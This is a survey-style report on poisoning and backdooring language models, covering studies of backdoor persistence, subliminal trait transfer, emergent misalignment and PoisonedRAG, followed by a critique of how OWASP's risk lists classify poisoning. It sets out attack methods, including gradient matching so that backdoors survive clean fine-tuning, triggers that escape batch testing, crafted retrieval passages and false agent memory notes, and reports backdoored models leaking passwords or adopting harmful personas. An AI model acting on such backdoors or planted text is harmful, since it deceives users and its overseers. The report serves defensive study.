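The backdoor that resisted both methods was in the smaller model. The original study compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, not for fine-tuning on good answers, so the effect of size is unsettled. Distillation made backdoors easier to remove, the reverse of the original result. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the removed backdoor returned when the researchers trained them to stop talking like pirates. The removal training also noticeably lowered the models' scores on general tests.

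*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) followed a backdoor through the training a company might use to turn a downloaded model into a programming agent. A marker in a code comment made the agent send a file of passwords to the attacker. The backdoor worked in all 100 test cases at first. After fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples, it worked in 8%, 20% and 7% of cases for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks then changed each result by at most one test case, to 7%, 20% and 8%.

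An attacker who plans for this can do better. If θ are the model's parameters and g_clean is the gradient from a clean training step, the loss on the backdoor afterwards is approximately

L_backdoor(θ) − η · (g_backdoor · g_clean)

A clean step therefore strengthens the backdoor when the two gradients point in similar directions, which is the same idea as gradient matching. Zhan and colleagues adjusted the model before release to lower the first term and raise the product of the gradients. This raised the backdoor's success rate after all the clean training from 20% to 76% on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 8% to 36% on the 30-billion-parameter model. A buyer would probably have rejected the larger model, though, because planting the original backdoor had cut the share of programming problems it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%.

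### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering relies on poison looking different from good data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case where it doesn't, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They deleted every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. The student often came to prefer the same animal.

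A likely explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it picks, and a student that learns to pick the same numbers shifts its parameters in a similar way and so acquires the preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers eliminated the effect by excluding from training only the digits on which teacher and student disagreed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity.

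The effect mostly vanishes when teacher and student are different models. Nief and colleagues found that it also depends on the rank of the LoRA adapter, which limits how complex the fine-tuning changes can be. Before training, an open model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred wolves, it did so in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. At rank 32, the rate fell to 12.9% when they removed the standard opening instructions that the model had seen in training.

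*Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the basic method worked on only one of four models and failed to transfer more complex ideas, such as the belief that AI is superior to humans. Yet even an effect limited to LoRA could affect the many customers who fine-tune with it. The effect was also reliable on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the company doesn't disclose how that service works.

Other researchers have found the effect in more realistic data. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models picked up a teacher model's preference for dolphins from its faithful paraphrases of other people's sentences, even when the sentences disparaged dolphins. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the effect in models that also process images.

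In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned it into an attack that uses ordinary instruction data and works between different models. Their teacher, Google's Gemma 3, answered Alpaca's questions briefly while under instructions to favour a target such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. They removed every answer that mentioned the target or that a judge model rated as at all favourable to it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on the remaining answers, named Catholicism as its favourite in 64% of answers to relevant questions, even after they randomly deleted a tenth of the data. A judge model given a full description of the attack flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. When GPT-4.1 was trained without the flagged examples, the rate was 66%.

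Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from their strongest defences marginal, but having another model reword every answer cut the Reagan preference in GPT-4.1 mini from 78% to 24%. In the main tests, every example in the dataset was poisoned, which matches the situation of a company that fine-tunes on a dataset someone else generated, but not that of an attacker who slips in a few examples. In a smaller test, the effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This differs from the 250-document finding, probably because the attack used no trigger and the clean answers to similar questions competed with the poisoned ones.

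Clarke and colleagues found the reverse when they added a trigger. They had a German-speaking teacher write 5,000 number lists for a user with a particular name. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained that name, and never otherwise. A company that tested the suspicious batch by training a model on it alone would have found nothing wrong. Detection may still be possible, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a method that can often put a dataset's hidden trait into words.

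### Narrow training with broad effects

Filters can also miss poison because the examples are much milder than the behaviour they cause. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Training data other than code can also cause it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

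*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that misaligned answers appeared when somewhere between 25% and 75% of a 6,000-example fine-tuning set was bad. An internal feature linked to the misaligned behaviour was already active at 5% bad data, before the answers changed. The paper also reports that about 35 training steps on good data reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that clean data can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chats. On standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer in the form of code, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. Even 5% insecure code had some effect. Models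 trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chats also behaved well except when the prompt resembled code.

In another test, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make money quickly, but it gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. It behaved as if it had a backdoor, although nobody had designed a trigger.

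Training data doesn't always need benign examples to confine misaligned behavior to prompts with a trigger. For models trained on medical data with a deliberate trigger, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports misaligned answers at 18.5% to 22.8% with the trigger and at most 0.5% without it, whether or not the training included benign examples. The spread of trained-in behavior to other topics may be predictable, since *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that how strongly a model shows a trained-in persona on the training topic often predicts how strongly it shows it elsewhere.

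A careful reviewer could reject insecure code or poisonous recipes, but poisoned data can also consist of examples that are harmless individually. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 90 innocuous facts that fit Hitler's biography, none of which identifies him on its own, and the model adopted a Hitler persona. They also demonstrated an inductive backdoor, in which the model infers both the behavior and its trigger. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator.

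Draganov and colleagues found that a judge model that was told what to look for caught every example in the Hitler dataset and wrongly flagged 0.07% of clean data. A defender who doesn't know the theme would find this much harder, because the facts are suspicious only when seen together.

Another of these datasets consists of 208 outdated bird names from an 1838 book. Training on them made GPT-4.1 answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, but the effect was much weaker in open models. Clarke and colleagues showed that open models can be more susceptible than this suggests. They trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on 600 examples with outdated bird names, each with the same user's name in the request, and it took on the 19th-century persona in about 8% of its answers to that user. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names and other users' names raised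 the rate to 71.9%.

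## How the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 classifies poisoning and skewing

OWASP drew up its Machine Learning Security Top 10 in 2023, before researchers had run most of the experiments on poisoning language models. Its examples involve older kinds of system, such as spam filters, credit models and cheque readers. Three entries cover poisoning and skewing (ML02, ML08 and ML10). ML06, on supply chain attacks, and ML07, on transfer learning attacks, also matter when a developer builds on someone else's data or model.

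### A draft since 2023

Sagar Bhure and Shain Singh contributed the first version, according to OWASP. Rob van der Veer reviewed an early text on Slack in February 2023 and became the third lead author of draft release v0.3. His comments are in Singh's GitHub issue *fix: merge review from @robvanderveer*. He objected to the title "Adversarial Attack" for ML01, because researchers also use that term for poisoning, and to "Neural Net Reprogramming" for ML10, because an attacker can change the parameters of any kind of model. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* still used both titles in August 2023, but v0.3 calls the entries Input Manipulation Attack and Model Poisoning.

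OWASP has changed the list little since 2023. The project's wiki was last edited on 24 August 2023, and in July 2026 the project page still labelled the list a draft. An unofficial Japanese translation from May 2026 has the same ten entries with the same 2023 numbers, though ML06 has changed from "AI Supply Chain Attacks" to "ML Supply Chain Attacks". The translated list of leaders has Ben Kereopa-Yorke in place of van der Veer.

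OWASP labels the Machine Learning Top 10 inconsistently. OWASP's *Other Projects* lists it as a Lab project, meaning it has produced a reviewed deliverable of value, while its repository has an Incubator badge, which marks projects still in development. The *Other Projects* page may be out of date, since it also lists the AI Exchange as an Incubator project, and OWASP's *AI Security Overview* says the Exchange became a flagship project in March 2025. The overview describes top 10 lists as "more for awareness", and its guide to OWASP's AI projects recommends the language-model list without mentioning the machine-learning one. Van der Veer founded the Exchange, so at least one lead author of the machine-learning list has put much of his effort into another project.

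OWASP had tried to write such a list before. Talal Albacha led the Top 5 Machine Learning Risks project, which the team introduced in a September 2017 webinar. It focused on the security of the learning phase, so poisoning was one of its main concerns. In one working session, announced in *OWASP Top 5 Machine Learning Risks*, the team planned to study a 2017 paper on planting backdoors through poisoned data and agree on how to rate the risk. It also intended to release a new list every year after a draft, community comments and a check at a conference. But the last news on the archived project page is from June 2018, and the download is still marked "TBD". None of the contributors named on the Top 5 page appears among those of the Top 10.

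### ML02: Data Poisoning Attack

OWASP defines data poisoning as manipulating the training data "to cause the model to behave in an undesirable way". In the first of two scenarios, the attacker gets mislabelled emails into a spam filter's training set by hacking the storage system, falsifying labels or bribing the people who assign them. In the second, the attacker adds many mislabelled examples to the training set of a model that sorts network traffic into types such as email and video streaming, which causes the network to misallocate its capacity.

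Both scenarios rely on wrong labels, and the spam scenario needs a break-in or a dishonest insider. The definition also covers backdoors, poisoned web pages and clean-label attacks such as the one on SpamBayes, but OWASP gives no example of these.

OWASP recommends eight controls:

- Several are ordinary data security: encrypted storage, limits on who can see the data and when, and keeping training data apart from production data.
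- Others check the data, by having several people label it, auditing it for tampering and looking for sudden changes in its distribution or labels.
- Two concern the model. The developer tests it on data kept out of training, and trains several models on different subsets so that an attacker would have to corrupt more than one.

### ML08: Model Skewing

The definition of model skewing is almost the same as ML02's definition of data poisoning, except that the attacker manipulates "the distribution of the training data". It doesn't mention feedback, which appears only in the loan scenario and the controls.

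OWASP recommends restricting access to the MLOps system (the software and routines for training, deploying and retraining models) and to its feedback loops. It also recommends verifying that feedback is genuine, cleaning it, looking for anomalies, comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and continuing to retrain on verified data. The entry describes the underlying weakness as a model's failure to reflect the distribution of its training data. Bias, bad sampling or an attacker can cause this, so this part of the entry covers more than security threats.

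Some commercial summaries present the loan scenario as a real incident from 2023, without giving a source. OWASP offers it only as an example and names no lender, date or loss.

### ML10: Model Poisoning

In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the model's parameters. In OWASP's scenario, a bank uses a model to read handwritten characters on cheques. The attacker makes the model read "5" as "2", then introduces forged cheques.

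OWASP's scenario makes the definition less clear, because the attacker might alter the images in the training set, which is data poisoning, or modify the parameters directly. Van der Veer had suggested leaving training data out of this entry to avoid this confusion. The v0.3 definition leaves it out, but the scenario still includes it.

The fraud doesn't make much sense either, because reading "5" as "2" turns a cheque for 500 into one for 200, which helps only the person paying. OWASP also says the system would process the forged cheques as valid, but a model that reads characters doesn't judge whether a cheque is genuine.

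Regularisation, one of the three recommended controls, also fits data poisoning better. It penalises large weights during training, which might limit the effect of a few poisoned images, but it cannot stop someone from editing the finished model file. The other two controls are robust model design and cryptography to protect the parameters from unauthorised access or changes. Only cryptography directly targets the attack in the definition, though it wouldn't help a developer who downloads a model that was tampered with before its publisher signed it.

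### Where ML06 and ML07 overlap with poisoning

ML06 covers attacks that modify or replace a library or model that a system uses, or the data that comes with it. That would include a poisoned dataset from a supplier, but in the entry's scenario an attacker uploads an altered copy of a common Python package and the victim installs it. All seven controls, such as checking signatures and reviewing code, concern packages, and none would detect a backdoor in a model's weights.

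ML07 covers attacks in which someone trains a model on one task and fine-tunes it on another to make it misbehave. In OWASP's scenario, the attacker trains a model on manipulated photos of faces, and a security firm later uses it to verify identities. OWASP doesn't explain how the attacker's model gets into the firm's system. Van der Veer wrote that he didn't understand how the scenario was supposed to work, but he thought the description matched a related attack, in which a developer obtains a pretrained model that someone has altered.

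Many known attacks fit more than one entry.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Closest entry | Also fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam that SpamBayes trains on | training emails | ML02 | ML08 |
| False "not spam" reports to Gmail | users' feedback | ML08 | ML02 |
| New images at a dataset's lapsed addresses | downloaded training data | ML02 | ML06 |
| PoisonGPT | a published model's parameters | ML10 | ML06, and ML07 if the recipient fine-tunes it |
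| Model replacement in federated learning | parameters sent to the server | ML10 | none |

ML04, Membership Inference Attack, also overlaps with data poisoning. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, and OWASP's scenario for it involves no tampering. But OWASP's definition describes manipulating the training data so that the model exposes sensitive information, which is data poisoning with a different goal.

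### What the risk scores measure

OWASP gives each entry five scores, some with a label. The scores appear to be out of 5, but OWASP doesn't define the scale or explain how to combine them.

| Entry | Exploitability | Application specific | Operations specific | Detectability | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML02 Data Poisoning | 3 (Moderate) | 4 | 3 | 2 (Difficult) | 4 (Moderate) |
| ML06 Supply Chain | 5 (Easy) | 5 | 3 | 5 (Easy) | 4 (Moderate) |
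| ML07 Transfer Learning | 5 (Easy) | 4 | 3 | 1 (Difficult) | 5 (Difficult) |
| ML08 Model Skewing | 5 (Easy) | 4 | 3 | 2 (Difficult) | 5 (Difficult) |
| ML10 Model Poisoning | 5 (Easy) | 4 | 4 | 3 (Moderate) | 3 (Moderate) |

"Technical" is the hardest score to interpret. It appears in a column headed "Impact", so a 5 should mean severe damage, but OWASP labels a 5 "Difficult". The note beside ML08's score also describes the difficulty of the attack, calling manipulation of the training data "a technically complex task". ML08 is therefore rated both easy to exploit and technically difficult, as are ML07 and ML01. A Japanese version of the entry, *ML08:2023 モデル歪曲 (Model Skewing)*, translates the heading as "technical impact" but keeps the label "difficult".

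The list's scores do not give a usable ranking of the entries, whether "Technical" means impact or difficulty. If it means impact, multiplying it by exploitability, a common way to estimate risk, gives 25 for ML07 and ML08, 20 for ML06, 15 for ML10 and 12 for ML02. Data poisoning (ML02) then ranks last of the five, although it has the highest place on the list, and skewing (ML08) scores more than twice as much although it corrupts a model in the same way. If "Technical" means difficulty, skewing is technically harder than data poisoning (5 against 4) but also easier to exploit (5 against 3).

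Adding up all five scores would be no better, because a high exploitability score is bad for the defender, while a high detectability score should be good. ML06 gets the top detectability score, yet OWASP warns in its scenario for ML06 that the attack can go unnoticed for a long time.

OWASP writes under every table of scores that the table is "only a sample" based on the scenario below it, and that the real risk depends on the system. The warning is fair, but it doesn't justify the scores for ML08. An exploitability score of 5 would suit a spam filter that learns from its users' reports, but the scores are supposed to describe the loan scenario, in which the attacker has to get false records into a lender's system. ML10 has a similar problem, since editing a downloaded model takes little effort but the scenario requires access to a bank's model or its training images.

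### Whether skewing is a separate threat

In his review, Van der Veer asked whether model skewing was the same as data poisoning, and wrote that he couldn't see a difference in the scenario or the description. Taken literally, the definitions cover the same attacks. Poisoned data that teaches the model anything different from the clean data has to change the distribution of the training data, as ML08 describes. The attacker can change that distribution only by manipulating the training data, as ML02 describes. The attack on the toy filter that looks for the word "invoice" meets both definitions.

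Other classifications treat the feedback loop as one way to poison data. O'Reilly's *Known Security Risks of ML Systems* describes retraining on new data as an opportunity for data poisoning, and Vassilev and colleagues classify the attacks on Tay and Gmail as poisoning.

The case for listing model skewing (ML08) separately from data poisoning (ML02) is that the attacks happen in different places and different people can stop them. ML02's scenarios involve a stored dataset and the people who label it, so whoever prepares the data is mainly responsible for defending it. In ML08, the data arrives through a live service, often from ordinary users, and the attacker can keep adjusting it as the model changes. Three of the six controls for ML08 (access limits, data validation and anomaly detection) have close equivalents in ML02. Checking the authenticity of feedback and comparing predictions with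 actual outcomes are specific to ML08. ML02 also recommends separating training data from production data, which a service that learns from its users can't fully do.

OWASP's AI Exchange is a precedent for classifying attacks by route. It organises threats by how and where an attack takes place, and OWASP explains that it therefore lists model theft in three places. The Exchange also distinguishes tampering with a model in the development environment from supplying one that is already poisoned. A list organised by route should name the route in its definitions, but ML08's definition leaves out the feedback loop.

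Model skewing is therefore better understood as data poisoning through the feedback loop than as a different kind of attack. A separate entry still helps a team plan its defences, because the ML02 scenarios wouldn't lead it to consider user feedback. When counting incidents or comparing risks, it is better to combine the two entries, because the Gmail campaigns would otherwise be counted twice.

The boundary between ML02 and ML10 is clearer, because changing data and editing parameters require different access and leave different evidence. However, it disappears if data is defined broadly enough. In his talk *The True Nature of Most Threats Behind AI-ML* (2026), Garcia, a security architect at JPMorgan Chase, defines data as anything stored as bits whose content shapes a model's behaviour, including the model's weights. He classes seven of the list's ten entries as data-centric. That supports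 his argument for spending more on data security, but an auditor who checked only the training set would still miss an edited model.

FINOS's *OWASP ML Security Top 10*, part of an AI governance framework for financial firms, refers to ML02, ML06, ML07 and ML09 (Output Integrity Attack) but not to ML08 or ML10, although OWASP set its scenarios for both in financial institutions. ML02's definition still covers skewing, but a bank that took its controls only from the ML02 entry would miss the advice to verify feedback and to check predictions against what borrowers actually did.

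## How the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications classifies poisoning, 2023 to 2026

OWASP has hardly changed its machine-learning list since 2023, but it has revised the Top 10 for LLM Applications twice. Poisoning ranked third in the 2023 edition, fourth in 2025 and fifth in 2026. Because the codes follow the ranking, LLM04 means Data and Model Poisoning in the 2025 edition and Supply Chain in the 2026 edition, so an audit that cites "LLM04" without a year could mean either.

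### One entry in three editions

The 2023 entry was LLM03, Training Data Poisoning. By its October 2023 revision, it already covered pretraining data, fine-tuning data and the data that developers turn into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a passage of text, which software can use to find other passages with a similar meaning.

The next edition, dated 2025 but released in November 2024, renamed the entry *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. The added word "Model" covers models that someone tampered with before the developer downloaded them. OWASP warns about malicious pickle files in shared model repositories and notes that backdoors are hard to find by testing. The entry's references include Tay, PoisonGPT, the study of web-scale datasets and the sleeper agents experiment.

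The 2025 OWASP entry names pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding as the stages where poisoning can occur. It mentions retrieval only as a safeguard, where OWASP recommends looking up documents while the model answers to reduce made-up facts. Some accounts overstate the change. Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*, for example, presents poisoning as no longer strictly a training risk because the entry now covers pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval from external sources.

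The 2025 text is loose in several places:

- OWASP calls poisoning an integrity attack, meaning one that makes predictions wrong, but the first harm it lists is degraded performance, the usual aim of an availability attack.
- It writes that split-view and frontrunning poisoning "exploit model training dynamics". Both exploit the way developers collect data, whatever happens in training afterwards.
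- It recommends testing a model with "adversarial techniques, such as federated learning". Federated learning is a way of training a model, and it gave the attacker an opening in the model replacement experiments.
- One of its five examples has no attacker at all. Users type in confidential information, which later turns up in answers to other people.

OWASP's website dates the 2026 edition to 3 August, though the cover first read 4 August. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes checks of the site on 5 and 12 August. By the second check, the document listed its publication date as undecided. The project's landing page still presented the 2025 list as the latest, so a team that looked only there that week would have used the old codes.

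The poisoning entry kept its name and became LLM05:2026. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), OWASP added "fine-tuning subversion" to this entry instead of making it a separate category. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* describes the new scope as an adversary corrupting data or model files so that the harmful behaviour is built in rather than injected while the model runs. This can happen during pretraining, fine-tuning or the creation of embeddings, through retrieval, or wherever a system that keeps learning takes in unchecked content. The last of these covers the feedback loop that OWASP's machine-learning list calls model skewing, so the language-model list needs no separate entry for it.

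A recent demonstration fits the phrase "fine-tuning subversion." Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, first showed that fine-tuning could make an open model switch JavaScript conventions even when the user had told it not to. She then planted a backdoor with ten poisoned examples, after which the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* puts the cost at under $100 and the time at about an hour. Because she ran the fine-tuning herself, the test better represents an attacker who alters an open model and republishes it than one who slips ten examples into a company's dataset.

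### Whether "the model will be fooled" fits poisoning

The project leads open the 2026 edition with advice for all ten risks: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They tell developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. This is sound advice against prompt injection, which nobody knows how to prevent reliably, and it also works against some poisoning. The command-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining made an agent download a script from the attacker's server. An agent that can't reach unknown servers can't download the script, even if its owner doesn't know about the backdoor.

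Limiting a model's tools and permissions helps much less when the harm is in the answer itself. A chatbot that has learned to favour one company's aircraft, or that repeats a false medical claim, can mislead readers without any permissions.

Eric's reading of the mitigations supports the same conclusion. Before opening the document, Eric predicted that about seven of the ten entries would mainly involve limiting permissions, checking authorisation outside the model and validating data where the system uses it. The count was six and a half, with poisoning as the half because its mitigations include sandboxing and anomaly detection but mostly concern managing data. Permission checks apply to one request at a time, while a poisoned model brings the same fault to every request.

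Poisoning is also harder to repair. HackerDNA notes that developers can't patch a poisoned model the way they patch a bug. The options are to recheck the data, retrain the model, or replace it.

### How OWASP set the 2026 order

Earlier editions rested on the judgement of practitioners, hundreds of whom voted on which risks matter most. For 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. According to ReversingLabs, the team built classifiers that read the records and found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, about 14%, had too little. The vote then counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter:

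result = 0.75 · vote + 0.25 · incidents

The project leads gave the vote more weight so that one noisy year of data would not overturn practitioners' judgement. They say the record's one-quarter weight is enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the record disagree widely.

The vote and the incident record differed most on two entries. Voters put prompt injection first, but based on incidents alone it would have missed the top ten. Misinformation, meaning wrong output that people or software act on, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. It rose from ninth place to seventh on the list.

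OWASP can't have simply averaged the two rankings, so a reader can't recompute the final order from the weights alone. Prompt injection ranked eleventh or lower by incidents, so its weighted average would be at least 0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · 11, or 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure did about equally well in both rankings. Second place in each would give it an average of 2 and the top spot, but it finished second. Either the formula combines scores that reflect how far apart the entries were, or the project leads used their own judgement at the end.

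Neither OWASP's announcement nor the trade press coverage of the method reports where poisoning stood in the vote or in the incident record. Its fall from fourth to fifth could have happened without any change in how people viewed it. Excessive Agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rose from sixth to third, which moved both Supply Chain and poisoning down one place.

Mend.io, which sells application-security tools, argues in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that practitioners are attuned to risks with an attacker behind them, such as injection, leakage and poisoning, while the incident record includes many costly failures in which the model was simply wrong. If so, the vote probably ranked poisoning higher than the incident data would support. This evidence is indirect, because Mend.io was commenting on misinformation and gave no figures for poisoning.

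### Why a hidden backdoor may never become an incident

OWASP attributes the small number of recorded prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's reasoning that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. This explanation assumes that defenders can see what they are blocking, which they usually can't when a backdoor is in a model's weights.

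Suppose a company uses a coding assistant with a backdoor like Paxton-Fear's. For the backdoor to appear in a public database as poisoning, several things have to happen in turn:

1. Someone notices the flaw in the generated code.
2. They suspect the model, although every coding model sometimes writes insecure code.
3. They find the trigger, or at least show that the flaw appears far more often under some condition than chance would allow.
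4. They trace the behaviour to tampering, which usually requires access to the training data or to an untampered copy of the model.
5. They publish the finding in enough detail for a classifier to sort it.

If each step succeeded half the time, about one backdoor in 32 would reach the database. The real odds are unknown, and steps three and four probably succeed much less than half the time. According to Digital Trends, Paxton-Fear's main worry is that there are few reliable ways to tell whether someone has manipulated a model. Engineers can take ordinary software apart to see what it does, but they have no comparable way to inspect published weights.

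An investigation that stops early may record poisoning under another heading. If it stops after step one, it finds only an ordinary software vulnerability. A poisoned model's false answer looks like Misinformation, which moved up the list because of the incident data. A poisoned model from a public hub could count as Supply Chain, which in 2026 includes third-party models, datasets and adapters. Malicious code in a model file is the easiest case to record, and the scans of model hubs mainly counted this.

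A low count for backdoors could therefore mean that attackers rarely plant them, that defenders block them or that nobody notices them, and the incident data can't show which. The difficulty of detection doesn't show that hidden backdoors are common, either. Carlini and colleagues looked for real split-view attacks and found no sign of one. For this entry, the vote measures how worried practitioners are, and their worry is based mostly on experiments like those described earlier.

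### Text planted in a document store

Many companies connect a language model to their own documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system converts a user's question into an embedding, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and gives them to the model along with the question. An attacker who can add text to the document store can change the answers without changing the model.

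Zou, Geng, Wang and Jia showed how little text this takes in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). Their attacker picks a question Q and a false answer R, and writes passages that meet two conditions:

- retrieval: the embedding of the passage is closer to the embedding of Q than those of the genuine passages are;
- generation: a model that reads the passage answers Q with R.

The two conditions call for different kinds of text, so the attack splits each passage in two. The first part resembles the question, and the second argues for the false answer in ordinary prose, which another language model can write. If attackers know the embedding software, they can tune the first part to it. Otherwise, the first part can repeat the question, since no other text is closer in meaning.

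Five such passages per question gave a success rate of about 90% in stores containing millions of texts. In a store of two million, five passages are one in 400,000, but as with the 250 pretraining documents, the share of the whole collection hardly matters. The system in the main tests retrieved only the five passages closest to the question, so the planted ones could fill everything the model read about it, however many passages on other subjects the store held. Retrieving more passages would let some genuine ones back in, but Zou and colleagues judged that and the other defences they tried insufficient.

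The attacker has to choose the questions in advance and needs a way to write to the store. Write access is easy to get if the store copies a public wiki and hard to get if it is a closed archive of contracts. The damage goes away when someone deletes the passages.

That last point makes the attack awkward to classify. LLM05:2026 lists retrieval among the places where poisoning can happen, as HackerDNA and Eric both confirm. But HackerDNA describes poisoned behaviour as built in and impossible to patch, and neither is true of PoisonedRAG. LLM09:2026, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, covers systems in which a similarity search stands between a data source and the model. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* places the poisoning of retrieval results in this category. The category fits the retrieval condition, which exploits the geometry of the embeddings. But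 the generation condition works through the meaning of the text, and a model would give the same false answer if a person pasted the passage into the chat.

Poisoning a document store may also fall under LLM01:2026, Prompt Injection. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that an injection written to a document store affects every later interaction that reads from it. PoisonedRAG belongs in this category only if a false statement counts as an injection, because its planted passages make claims but contain no commands. The model relies on the documents it receives, as its designers intended.

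Small changes to the attack shift it from one entry to another.

| What the attacker does | What it changes | Closest 2026 entry | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants a document containing an instruction to the model | the model's input | LLM01 | deleting the document |
| Plants a document stating a falsehood, as in PoisonedRAG | the model's input | LLM05 or LLM09 | deleting the document |
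| Uses the similarity search to infer what another customer has stored | nothing, but information leaks | LLM09 | separating customers' data in the search index |
| Plants a false document that the company later uses for fine-tuning | the model's parameters | LLM05 | retraining or replacing the model |

OWASP seems to have intended some of this overlap. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes a diagram in the new edition that arranges the ten risks in three rings. The outer ring holds the points of entry (prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning), the middle ring holds amplifiers such as weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and the centre holds the final harms, such as misinformation. PoisonedRAG passes through all three rings, from a planted text through the similarity search to a false answer. According to the article, the amplifiers have dashed outlines because they can belong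 to more than one ring.

The diagram describes the attack well but doesn't show which controls to apply. According to Eric, the main mitigations for LLM09 are fine-grained access control and a vector database that respects each user's permissions. These keep outsiders from writing to the store but don't stop a trusted contributor from writing something false. Knowing who wrote each passage, which belongs with LLM05, would help with that. In the 2025 poisoning entry, OWASP suggested keeping user-supplied information in a vector database so that developers can correct it without retraining. This makes correction easier, but it also makes retrieval attacks more relevant because those users can change what the model reads immediately, without a training run.

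PoisonedRAG is distinct from data poisoning in the narrow sense, but both begin when untrusted text enters a collection that the system later treats as reliable, which matters to someone planning defences.

### Poisoned memory in agents

Agents often keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or the outcome of a task. Suppose an email leads an agent that pays invoices to save a false note that a supplier's invoices are already approved. The agent will read that note in every later session, even after the email is gone. The effect lasts, as the effect of poisoning does, although no model parameter has changed.

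OWASP has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its first edition came out on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, and includes Memory and Context Poisoning as ASI06. The project leads, quoted by Help Net Security, say the LLM list covers a model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list applies once the model has tools it can call, memory between sessions and downstream consequences.

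The LLM list doesn't quite follow the rule. Invicti reports that Prompt Injection (LLM01) now covers injections that persist in memory, and HackerDNA reports that Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09) covers agent memory held in a vector database. An auditor could therefore put the invoice note under LLM01 because of how it got in, LLM09 because of where the agent stores it, or ASI06 because of the kind of system it is in. ASI06 is the most useful of the three because the payment does the harm and the agentic list covers what agents do.

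If the company later trains a new model on records of the agent's sessions, the false note may end up in the training set. It becomes data poisoning in the narrow sense only if that happens.

### How three other schemes place the same attacks

OWASP's AI Exchange sorts threats by route, with separate categories for data poisoning, development-environment model poisoning and supply-chain model poisoning. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev et al., 2025, replacing a January 2024 edition), sorts poisoning attacks on ordinary classifiers by goal into availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning, and lists model poisoning alongside them. For generative AI, it places data and model poisoning under supply-chain attacks. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists techniques that an attacker can chain together. AML.T0020, Poison Training Data, covers changing training data or its labels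 to embed a weakness that the attacker can use later. AML.T0018 covers manipulating the model itself, including by training it on poisoned data.

The table places five attacks from earlier sections and PoisonedRAG. Where a scheme doesn't name an attack, the placement follows its definitions.

| Attack | OWASP AI Exchange | NIST, 2025 edition | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
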